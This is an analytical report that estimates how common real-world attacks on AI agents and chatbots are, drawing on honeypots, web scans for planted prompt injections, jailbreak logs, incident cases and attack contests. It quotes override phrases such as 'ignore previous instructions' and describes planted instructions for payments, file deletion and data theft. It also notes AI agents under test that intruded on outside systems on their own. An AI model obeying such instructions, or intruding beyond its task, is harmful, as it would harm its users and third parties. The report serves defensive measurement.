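Palisade's and AWS's decoys attracted different visitors. Palisade's imitated an ordinary login service, where password-guessing scripts make enormous numbers of attempts, so even a busy group of AI agents would have accounted for a tiny share. AWS's intruder came to an MCP server, where AI agents may make up a far larger share of visitors even if they are no more common among attackers in general.

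The tests differed as well. Palisade required a visitor to follow an embedded prompt, so it would have counted an agent that ignored the prompt as a script. AWS looked for speed and adaptation, which would also detect agents that ignore prompts, but classifying visitors this way depends on judgement. The experiment by Pasquini and colleagues suggests that Palisade's older test would still get a reaction from some current agents, but would also warn many of them that they were in a decoy.

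Some agents are also good at spotting decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests in which an attack agent called Rouxii identified 97% of open-source decoys when its prompt included clues for spotting them, and 19% when it didn't. As attackers learn to add such clues, decoys may miss more agents, and the number detected could fall while the real number rises.

The published cases also lack a common denominator for calculating how often intruders are AI agents. Palisade reported every attempt, including the millions that failed its test. AWS described one striking intrusion but did not say how many sessions it had checked for signs of AI. Even if detection were perfect, there are so few confirmed agents that the true rate could fall anywhere in a wide range.

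Measuring a trend reliably would require running the same decoys, with the same test, for several years. Pasquini and colleagues plan to run a large network of their decoys to track which models attackers use. A small first deployment has already caught real agents, including one that ran DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests included neither that model nor that harness. The researchers describe such findings as sparse and give no rate.

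*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes AI agents under test that also intruded on outside systems, with no criminal behind them. Routine activity theory can account for this only if a "motivated offender" is anything that pursues a goal the target would serve, whether or not a person intended the crime. A suitable target and a missing guardian still matter. But the number of offenders then depends on how many capable agents are running and how well their developers confine them, as well as on how many people are willing to break the law.

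## Scans of the web for instructions planted for agents

The decoys could not record planted instructions, but many are on public web pages, where researchers can look for them. Researchers search a web archive for phrases typical of prompt injections, then discard pages that only discuss prompt injection. Because they know how many pages they searched, they can calculate what share of them contain planted instructions.

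### How a scan works

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Their half contained 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly one website.)

The researchers collected known injections from research papers and company reports, then added variants by swapping in synonyms, such as "forget past commands" for "ignore previous instructions". The final list had 3,963 phrases. They used an algorithm that searches a page for all the phrases in one pass, because running a language model over a billion pages would have cost too much.

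The search found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Many were false alarms, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues therefore grouped similar matches and checked by hand whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine or merely described one. They accepted matches in HTTP headers without this check. Headers contain technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers do not display, so a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" is unlikely to be there by accident.

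They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages of 285 hosts.

### How common planted instructions are

The prevalence by page is

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 per million

or one page in about 124,000. By host it is 285 out of 24,834,442, or about one in 87,000.

The host rate better indicates how many people plant instructions, because an operator can put the same line on every page of a site with one change. In a wider dataset that Khodayari and colleagues also collected, five of the ten most widespread wordings each appeared on only one or two hosts, yet those five covered up to 3,368 pages. The page rate is closer to what an agent would encounter, but only if it picked pages at random.

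Both rates are lower bounds, because a phrase search finds only the wording on its list. If the list catches 10% of planted instructions, the true page rate would be 80 per million instead of 8, or one page in 12,500, which is still rare. Nobody has measured the share that the list catches. It is probably lowest for the most careful attackers, who have a reason to disguise their text from scanners as well as from people.

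### Who wrote them

Site operators placed 80.6% of the confirmed instructions in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% came from people who publish on somebody else's platform, such as employers posting job adverts. Ordinary users wrote the remaining 1.8%, or 220 instructions, for example in forum comments.

Those 220 appeared on 81 of the 285 hosts, so users' comments matter more than their share suggests. An agent's owner may trust a well-run forum without knowing what strangers have written in its threads.

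More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers. Many agents never show headers to the model, so whether these instructions reach the model depends on the software that fetches the page.

The wider set adds results from Censys and Shodan, commercial scanners that also find servers no other site links to. It contains 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. It can't show how common such instructions are, because Khodayari and colleagues retrieved only the responses that matched their phrases, not the millions that didn't.

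Much of the planted text is copied. When texts that differ by only a few words are grouped together, 54 templates cover 95% of the 15,387 instructions. One template, which tells a model to return a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, almost exactly once on each. That regularity suggests that one operator or one piece of software put it there. As with source addresses on the decoys, there may be far fewer actors than hosts.

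### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the wider set by aim. An instruction could have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Typical request | Instructions | Pages | Hosts | Pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Return random numbers | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 | 6.1 |
| Content protection | Do not train on this page | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 | 2.8 |
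| Bot detection | If you are an AI, include a certain phrase | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 | 2.0 |
| Unclear | Drop your task and do something else | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 | 1.2 |
| Reputation manipulation | Give only a positive review | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 | 1.0 |
| Data theft | Reveal your hidden instructions | 13 | 10 | 10 | 0.008 |

The last column divides the number of pages by 1.2 billion. These rates are somewhat too high because 2,046 of the 11,722 pages came from Censys and Shodan rather than Common Crawl.

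The researchers class disruption as offensive, and content protection and bot detection as defensive. But disruption and content protection appear largely on the same hosts. At least 1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had both. One example tells the model to return random numbers, then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Whoever wrote it is apparently spoiling the output to protect the content. So calling most planted instructions "offensive" would fit the paper's categories but mislead readers about the people who planted them.

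A small, more worrying part of the disruption category includes 157 instructions, on 24 hosts, to run commands that do things like delete files or database tables. Attempts to manipulate reputation include product promotion, demands that the model cite a page as the authority on its topic, and 48 texts that promote a job candidate to software that screens applications.

### Whether a site owner is an attacker

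Most people who plant instructions are site owners who want to keep bots out, or at least know when one has visited. The usual alternative is robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid, but AI agents don't consistently respect it. In terms of routine activity theory, these owners would see the agent as the offender and their text as the guardian.

The person using the agent might see it differently, because a planted instruction can give random numbers to a customer whose assistant is looking up the opening hours as well as to a company that copies the whole site. Some owners also do more than refuse access. Google found one text that lures agents to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources. A command to delete the files on a visitor's machine is hard to justify as a protective measure.

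Plenty of text aimed at agents is harmless. Google has a category for helpful guidance, such as a request to include relevant context in summaries. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report on planted instructions, carries a notice telling AI agents not to follow its examples.

It seems best to judge the people who plant these instructions by what would happen to the agent's user if the instructions worked. If only reputation manipulation, destructive commands and data theft count as attacks, the wider set has at most 1,408 pages with attacks, or about 1.2 per million. Counting data theft alone gives about one page in 120 million. Agent builders still have to deal with all 8 pages per million, because random numbers in a summary are a fault whoever caused them. But most of those pages are weak evidence of how many people want to rob an agent's user.

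### Whether models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted instructions they found work. They randomly selected 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

The format of the page affected compliance more than the size of the model did. Compliance averaged 3.9% when the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, and 1.1% when they left its HTML in place. The HTML shows the model that a sentence was hidden from human readers, whereas in plain text the sentence looks like any other. The highest rate was 8%, for the three smallest models on plain text.

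The lowest rate, 0.2%, was for the full server response, including headers. This is partly an artefact, because about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly when the input was too long for the model, and a failed run doesn't show that the model resisted the injection. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

These rates are for crude text, often written as a joke or a protest, and for a task in which the model could only write a summary. The best-known model tested was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The results show that the planted instructions on the web in 2025 mostly failed. They don't show what a skilled attacker could achieve, which attack contests measure better.

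A test from October 2026 suggests that the user's wording can strongly affect whether an agent follows planted instructions. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that three Claude models running in Claude Code detected test instructions in headers and did not act on them by default. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in 7 of 9 runs.

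### Google's scan and the 32% rise

Google's scan, published in April 2026, also used Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. Google first searched for phrases common in planted instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess what each suspicious text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

Google found helpful guidance, attempts to keep agents out, pranks, search optimisation, and malicious instructions aimed at data theft or destruction. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes a prank that told assistants to tweet like a baby bird. For search optimisation, some site owners told assistants to call their company the best. The data theft instructions told agents to collect credentials and email them to a given address.

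The malicious examples were crude. In 2025, researchers had published effective ways to steal data through planted instructions, but Google saw no significant use of them. Google thought most people who planted destructive commands were running experiments or playing pranks.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious class grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute counts, so readers cannot determine how common these pages are or how significant the increase is. A 32% increase could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33, or from 25,000 to 33,000. The smaller rise could be due to chance, or to a single website putting the same line on eight more pages.

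Data from Khodayari and colleagues provides some evidence of how quickly such text appears and disappears. They looked up older copies of their 9,676 pages and found that 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. This figure may make planted text seem more durable than it is, because the sample includes only pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and leaves out those whose owners had removed it.

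Researchers revisited instructions placed in the visible structure of a page, rather than in headers or code comments, and found that 34% had gone by January 2026. Some had been in job adverts that had closed. With that much turnover, a change over three months could depend heavily on which pages the archive collected.

### Individual cases of attempted fraud

Security companies have also published collections of individual cases, including attempts at fraud, which hardly appear in the scans. In March 2026, Unit 42 described 12 cases in detail, along with a scam advert for "military glasses". The advert's page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Whoever wrote them used several languages and disguised lettering, so this was more than a prank. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a real ad checker.

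Others among the 12 tried to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan or send $5,000 through PayPal. In April, Sewani described ten cases for the security company Forcepoint in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Two involved payments. One of these was the same $5,000 request, on a site that Unit 42 had already listed, so adding the two reports' totals would count it twice.

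The $5,000 request may not have been a serious attempt. The PayPal account has the same name as one of the two websites that carried the text, which is an odd choice for a thief. Several of Sewani's other cases look like jokes or notices from site owners. One author wanted agents to credit him by name and repeat the word "cows". Another page cites copyright in forbidding agents to answer questions about it, and suggests a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes a third case as theft of API keys, but the text also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking puzzles. Its author may have wanted only to stop people from solving a puzzle with AI.

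These collections sound more alarming than the scans partly because their cases were chosen for interest. A reader sees ten or twelve striking pages out of a billion mostly dull ones. Unit 42 also rates severity by what an agent is told to do, because it can rarely see whether an attack worked. A hidden comment on a small website telling AI systems to delete their database therefore counts as "critical", although it would affect only an agent that obeyed it and was able to delete a database.

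Unit 42 reports that the aim was irrelevant output in 28.6% of its data, data destruction in 14.2% and getting past content moderation in 9.5%. It gives no totals, and these shares would roughly fit 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, or the same proportions of 21,000. Both companies sell protection against such attacks.

Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition but said that their data did not show coordination. People could also produce similar wording without any organisation by copying a sentence from a blog post. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

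Better evidence of organised fraud came in July 2026, when the security company Zscaler described two campaigns. In the first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a fake documentation page for programmers carried instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and to pay in cryptocurrency. In the second, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the real DeBank site. SC Media reports that Zscaler linked the person behind the payment scam to ten code repositories, all tied to malicious sites aimed at agents. Some of these included requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

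The actor used search-engine tricks to rank the sites highly, which brings more agents to them. A $3 payment may be small enough for an agent to make without asking anyone. The documentation site also tried to cheat human programmers, so the actor could make money from it even if every agent refused.

Zscaler tested its own agent on the payment scam with 26 models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. Nobody seems to have shown that a real victim's agent paid. Yet the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses. Infosecurity Magazine mentions payments only in Zscaler's tests. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would record a successful fraud without good evidence that one happened.

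### Scans since the summer of 2026

Newer scans have looked at places where site owners address agents on purpose. Andrews, working for Signals Corps, which sells security for agents, read the headers of 217 million page responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Headers written for AI systems came from 7,959 sites, and nearly all pointed agents to another resource, such as a file with guidance for AI. Only 30 of the sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

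The guidance file is usually called llms.txt. A Signals Corps scan from October found injection attempts in the files of 2 out of 113,457 sites, or one in about 57,000. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* covers a larger collection from July, with 587,302 usable files. Search Engine Journal reports that ten files met Common Crawl's strictest test for injections. If Common Crawl applied that test to the whole collection, the rate is one in about 59,000.

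These rates are surprisingly close to the one host in 87,000 that Khodayari and colleagues found. The agreement is partly luck, since one of the rates is based on two cases and the scans used different definitions. Still, in three separate counts of public websites, roughly one site in tens of thousands contained planted instructions.

### What the scans miss

Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google said in April that it would study social media separately, but no such study seems to have appeared by early December.

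The closest substitute is *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a student's paper on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The paper classed 13,799 of 137,014 Moltbook items as injections, or about 10%. That is more than 12,000 times the rate per page on the open web.

The figure should be treated with caution because the classification was Keane's own and a single account produced many of the injections in an earlier, smaller sample. Keane also reports a rate of 18.85% for that sample, but the stated counts (4,209 out of 47,735) give 8.8%. Even if the true figure for Moltbook were only 1%, an agent reading posts there would encounter planted instructions far more often than one reading ordinary websites. This fits routine activity theory's prediction that what an agent reads matters more than how well known the agent is.

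These scans don't cover private email or documents, which an attacker who wants to reach one company's agent would probably use instead of a public page. A website can also show planted text only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler. Andrews found 139 sites that already had the means to do this, since their headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot. A scan of an archive would miss injections hidden this way, though none of this proves that sites are hiding them.

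Agents also don't visit pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, which agents presumably visit more often, so 8 per million would be too high for an agent that sticks to well-known sites. Job listings and shopping sites had raised rates even at some higher levels of popularity, so an agent that applies for jobs or compares prices may encounter more planted instructions. Fraudsters who push their pages up the search results, as in the campaigns that Zscaler described, can raise the rate for a particular kind of search without noticeably changing the average for the whole web.

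Many planted instructions may never be read. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) reports that 97% of llms.txt files received no visits in May 2026, based on traffic data from the marketing company Ahrefs. Ordinary pages probably get more visits, since people and search engines have other reasons to open them.

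## Operators' logs, incident records, criminal forums and surveys

Organisations that run chatbots can see in their logs what people type, though few publish figures. Decoys have no customers whose messages they could record, and web scans don't capture chat messages.

### How often real users try a jailbreak

The most useful recent figure comes from the British government. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two trials of an assistant that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. The 10,777 recruited users asked 26,508 questions, and the Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts. The rate is

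508 / 26,508 ≈ 1.9%

or one question in 52. At most 4.7% of the users can have been responsible, and fewer if some of them tried more than once.

The Service reports that its safeguards stopped all 508. The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes a language model that marks each question as a pass or a fail. If the count comes from this checker, as seems likely, any attempt it missed would be counted neither as an attempt nor as a success. The checker could also fail ordinary questions by mistake. If it did this to 1% of the 26,000 ordinary questions, 260 of the 508 attempts would be false alarms.

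GOV.UK Chat isn't quite an agent either. It takes no actions for users and answers only from published guidance, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a description of the tool by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT). It has no refunds to give or customer records to leak, so most people who tried to jailbreak it were presumably just curious. A shop's agent might attract more attempts, from people with more to gain.

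Older estimates rely on public collections of conversations, mostly from 2023 and 2024. One of the first, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), supplied 50 jailbreak conversations for testing models but did not report how common jailbreaks were. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled six collections and labelled 110,229 of 2,224,629 conversations (5.0%) as jailbreaks.

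That label is very loose. Software scored each conversation for toxicity, and a toxic message from the user was enough for the conversation to count as a jailbreak, whatever the user wanted. The label could therefore include someone who swore at the model over a failed recipe, and it would miss a customer who politely claimed that the refund limit no longer applied. About 78,000 of the conversations came from participants in AI hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, who are not typical users.

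Even toxicity is hard to measure consistently. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT conversations, one classifier flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic and another flagged 6.05%. Both flagged only 3.73% of messages, while at least one flagged 10.4%. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) reports that people try more jailbreaks on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones, so collections like *WildChat* probably overstate the jailbreak rate for a service where users have accounts.

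Creo and colleagues also found that the conversations they labelled as jailbreaks were hardly more complex than the rest on measures such as vocabulary and readability. They conclude that users seldom write sophisticated attacks. This is plausible but not certain, because their labelling would miss a skilled attacker who stayed polite.

*Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of online communities that share prompts, provides better evidence that most of these people are amateurs. Of 7,308 accounts that uploaded prompts, 803 posted jailbreaks, and 632 of those did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days. Other users copy the posted jailbreaks. In WildChat, one ready-made jailbreak involving a "4chan user" appeared 408 times but came from only 56 people.

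*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of these, 231 (25.5%) said they had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. The paper also gives this share as 28%, apparently because it leaves out people who did not answer the question. Among the 351 who had ever met a refusal, about two thirds had tried to get round it.

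Roughly equal numbers of them were seeking entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits or looking for particular information. One person needed a gory scene for a book they were writing. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this.

| Source | What it counted | Count | Out of | Rate | How detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Jailbreak attempts | 508 | 26,508 questions | 1.9% | Probably by a language model |
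| Creo and colleagues | Conversations with toxic user messages | 110,229 | 2,224,629 conversations | 5.0% | Toxicity scores |
| *WildChat* | Toxic user messages | Not stated | All user messages | 3.7% to 10.4% | Two toxicity classifiers |
| Grosse and Ebert | People who had ever tried to get round a refusal | 231 | 906 weekly users | 25.5% | Users' own answers |

The figures of a quarter of users and 2% of questions can both be right. If a typical user asks 500 questions a year, and a quarter of users try two jailbreaks each in that time, only one question in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt. The rate for GOV.UK Chat may be higher because its users asked an average of only two or three questions each, and people often test a new tool before they start using it normally.

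### What AI companies and security software report

The big AI companies see far more conversations than anyone else, but their reports on misuse give no comparable rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company calls these its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 banned accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, chosen because it knew enough about them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also consists of case studies. System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, usually give the share of test attacks that succeed, not how often strangers attack.

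The misuse reports and most official warnings are mainly about attacks made with AI, in which a criminal uses a model to help rob or deceive somebody. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents, and in December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure. The victims of these attacks may not have an AI agent at all. Anthropic's report does list prompt injection against LiteLLM and OpenClaw among the methods of opportunistic hackers, but it gives no count.

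Netskope, which sells software that monitors how employees use AI, has an alert category for prompt injection and jailbreaking. IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double* reports that 87.52% of Netskope alerts were about users sending sensitive data to an AI application. That leaves at most 12.48% for the six other categories, including prompt injection. The prompt injection category covers both employees trying to get around a company filter and outsiders planting instructions. The percentages are shares of alerts, so they don't measure the proportion of conversations that contain an attack.

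### Attacks that became incidents

Incident databases collect attacks and failures that somebody noticed and wrote about. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news reports. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, includes case studies of both real attacks and exercises by researchers, so a count of its case studies would mix the two. Neither collection records how many agents were running without trouble. Individual cases are therefore more informative than totals. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for AI security incidents.

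The largest well-documented case involved Meta. In March 2026 the company announced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems on Facebook and Instagram. Strangers then asked it to change the email addresses on other people's Instagram accounts, and it did (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) lists Barack Obama's account among those affected. Meta later disclosed that more than 20,000 accounts had been stolen (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*).

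The attackers were account thieves, not researchers, and they needed very little skill. The assistant could change an address and did not properly check who was asking, so in the terms of routine activity theory, access was easy and the guardian was missing. The 20,000 figure is the number of victims, not attackers, and calculating a base rate would also require the number of ordinary requests to the assistant.

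According to Sophos, a security company, intruders in 2025 used access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that Salesloft provides for other firms' websites, to get into customer databases held with Salesforce and steal data. These tokens work much like stored passwords. The thieves attacked through the server, so they did not have to fool the chatbot. A count of prompt injections would miss this case, although the customers lost data because they had connected a chatbot to it.

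Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, also took AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Intruders had tried to steal model access from decoys too, but this case had real victims, so the motive is not just a product of the decoys' design.

Researchers carried out many of the other published attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Counting headlines from that month can overstate researchers' share of attacks, because researchers want people to know about their attacks, while criminals have every reason to keep a working method quiet. The Meta flaw had been around for months before the press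 wrote about it, according to Telegram messages reviewed by the news site 404 Media.

Researchers break agents easily, so it is puzzling that there are not more criminal cases. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter post from January 2026, suggests that this may be partly because attacks go unnoticed. Its author spent a year asking people whether they would know if someone targeted their AI systems, and the answer was nearly always no. The author also claims that a team of professional testers compromised every AI system it examined within hours.

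The post treats the two-address campaign that GreyNoise recorded as the first public confirmation that a criminal was targeting AI systems. That claim holds only under a narrow definition, because the Drift theft came earlier. The post's point about detection is more convincing. Instagram users notice when they lose their accounts, but a shop may never find out that its agent gave away a customer list. Incident records probably undercount such thefts.

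### What offenders discuss on forums

If attacks on agents were a thriving criminal business, offenders would probably discuss methods and sell tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such activity in a Cambridge archive of underground forums. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

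They found almost no practical talk of exploiting companies' use of language models, apart from some minor discussion of easily hacked websites that people had built with AI. Forum members mentioned attacks on corporate chatbots only when repeating the news. In a later sample, running to July 2026, members discussed agents mostly as a way to automate dull administrative work.

These offenders mainly use AI as a tool, often an unimpressive one. They fill websites with generated text to earn advertising money, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. They are very interested in jailbreaks, but mostly to get models to help with their own projects. After late 2024 they increasingly complained that new jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards hold back ordinary offenders.

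Some of the discussions come close to attacks on agents. Marketers compare ways to make chatbots mention their brands, and one claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that a chatbot used on a particular subject. Some planted instructions have the same aim, but these marketers publish large amounts of material online instead of giving the model orders. In late 2025, another forum member wondered whether bots "actually process these payloads" or just copy the page and leave. This seems to be about planted instructions, though Hughes and colleagues treat it as a remark about using AI to carry out attacks.

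There is also an active trade in chatbot accounts, and sellers sometimes cheat their customers. Since January 2026 the researchers have seen more fake offers of Claude access. Sophos separately reports sales of keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. An advert for cheap access is therefore weak evidence of a stolen key, because the seller may have bought the access legitimately or may have none to sell.

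The study does not mention attacks against agents. This is good evidence about open forums up to mid-2026, but it has two gaps. First, the researchers found threads by searching for words such as "AI", "LLM", "GPT" and "prompt", which a thread about tricking a shop's "support bot" might not contain. Second, the study covers only forums that anyone can join. People were sharing the Meta flaw in Telegram groups, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some offenders may have moved to Telegram and Discord. They would still expect a successful method to produce some kind of market on the forums, but the Meta method was so simple that there was little to sell.

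Security companies describe more activity than the Cambridge study does. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, found jailbreak activity on forums, Telegram and elsewhere between July 2025 and July 2026. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* argues that abuse is moving towards prompt injection and the tools that agents use. These findings don't necessarily contradict the Cambridge study, because Bitsight looked in more private places and describes the abuse that exists without measuring how common it is. Stevens also concedes that much of the early material was unverified and often failed.

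Hughes and colleagues suggest that criminals have little interest because most companies have not yet managed to automate their work fully with agents. If they are right, a market could appear quickly once more agents can move money or change accounts by themselves.

### Surveys of organisations

Surveys can uncover attacks that never make the news. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues have run several surveys of people who build or use machine learning at work. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) confirmed that attacks on such systems were already happening in industry, but many respondents worried more about conventional security. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that this lack of concern was partly justified, because few companies gave outsiders much access to their models.

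That reassurance is now out of date, since anyone can use a public-facing agent. Employees have also made it easier to attack chatbots through the content they are given. In Grosse and Ebert's 2024 survey, 39% of the 601 people who used chatbots at work had given them material that somebody else created, and 24% had connected them to another program, such as email or a calendar. About 12% had done both, and a planted instruction needs both to do much damage. These figures measure exposure, not attacks, and by 2026 exposure was growing fast. Netskope saw the number of people using remote MCP servers rise by 250% in ten weeks.

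Questions about the number of attacks or the money lost are much less reliable. Florêncio and Herley explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000 and nobody else lost anything. The average loss is $50, so the estimate for a population of 200 million is $10 billion, based entirely on one unchecked answer. Other respondents' errors don't cancel out exaggerations, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

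A survey about agents would have the same problem, and it would be worse because companies count attacks in different ways. If 499 companies each reported ten attacks on their agents, and one reported a million because its firewall counts every request, the average would be about 2,010 per company, although the typical company reported ten. The median would be a better summary, but it can't be multiplied by the number of companies to give a national total.

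Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but they are unreliable for rare events. If 2% of companies have had an agent exploited and all of them say so, while 3% of the others say yes by mistake, the survey result will be 4.9%, and well over half of the yes answers will be wrong. Grosse and Ebert's figure of 25.5% is safer because the behaviour is common, so one answer barely changes the result. Their respondents could still have forgotten an attempt or preferred not to mention it.

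### The direction of the biases

Under-reporting, publicity and commercial interests affect each kind of evidence differently.

| Source | What makes attacks look rarer | What makes attacks look more common or more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' logs | Detectors miss unfamiliar attempts, and operators rarely publish failures | False alarms, and public datasets that attract anonymous users |
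| AI companies' misuse reports | Each company sees only attackers who use its own models | Companies choose their most striking cases |
| Incident records | Victims do not notice or do not tell anyone | Researchers' demonstrations and unproven losses |
| Open forums | Careful offenders talk in private | Boasts, fake offers and repeated news stories |
| Surveys | Respondents do not know about an attack or will not admit to it | A few huge answers and mistaken claims to be a victim |

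These errors affect different quantities, so they don't cancel out. Under-reporting mainly hides successful attacks, particularly quiet data thefts. Publicity makes researchers and criminals with unusual methods seem a larger share of attackers than they are. Neither much affects the count of bored users who try a jailbreak, which depends mostly on how the operator defines and detects attempts.

Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Operators have an incentive to play down attacks, because they want people to trust their agents. They can publish the number of attacks they blocked without damaging that trust, but they have good reason not to disclose the ones that worked.

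## Attack contests and the adversaries that research assumes

Attack contests report how many attacks worked, a number that operators rarely publish. An organiser puts AI agents in a simulated workplace, offers prizes to people who can make them misbehave, and counts the successes. NIST, whose AI centre worked on the latest large contest, describes such events as a way to assess security "in the face of adversarial pressure". Because the organiser supplies that pressure, a contest can measure how often an agent fails when someone competent and motivated attacks it, but not how often such attacks happen in ordinary use.

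### Results of the large contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built with 22 models, in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Prizes totalled $171,800. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

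The success rate depends on the denominator. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, Zou puts it at one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The paper divides by user sessions, which gives an average of 12.7%. On that measure, planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and attacks through conversation 5.7%. When Khodayari and colleagues tested planted instructions found on real web pages, models followed only 1.6% of them. The models and tasks differed, but much of the gap is probably due to differences in skill between the people who wrote the instructions.

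*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer contest that dealt only with planted instructions. Participants usually had a harder task, because they had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and also hide it from its user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their makers have since replaced both of these models.

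Even 0.5% is a lot for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

which is 39% for 100 attempts and 95% for 585, the average number that each participant made. The real attempts were not independent, and nobody got Opus 4.5 to fail in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Still, successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts.

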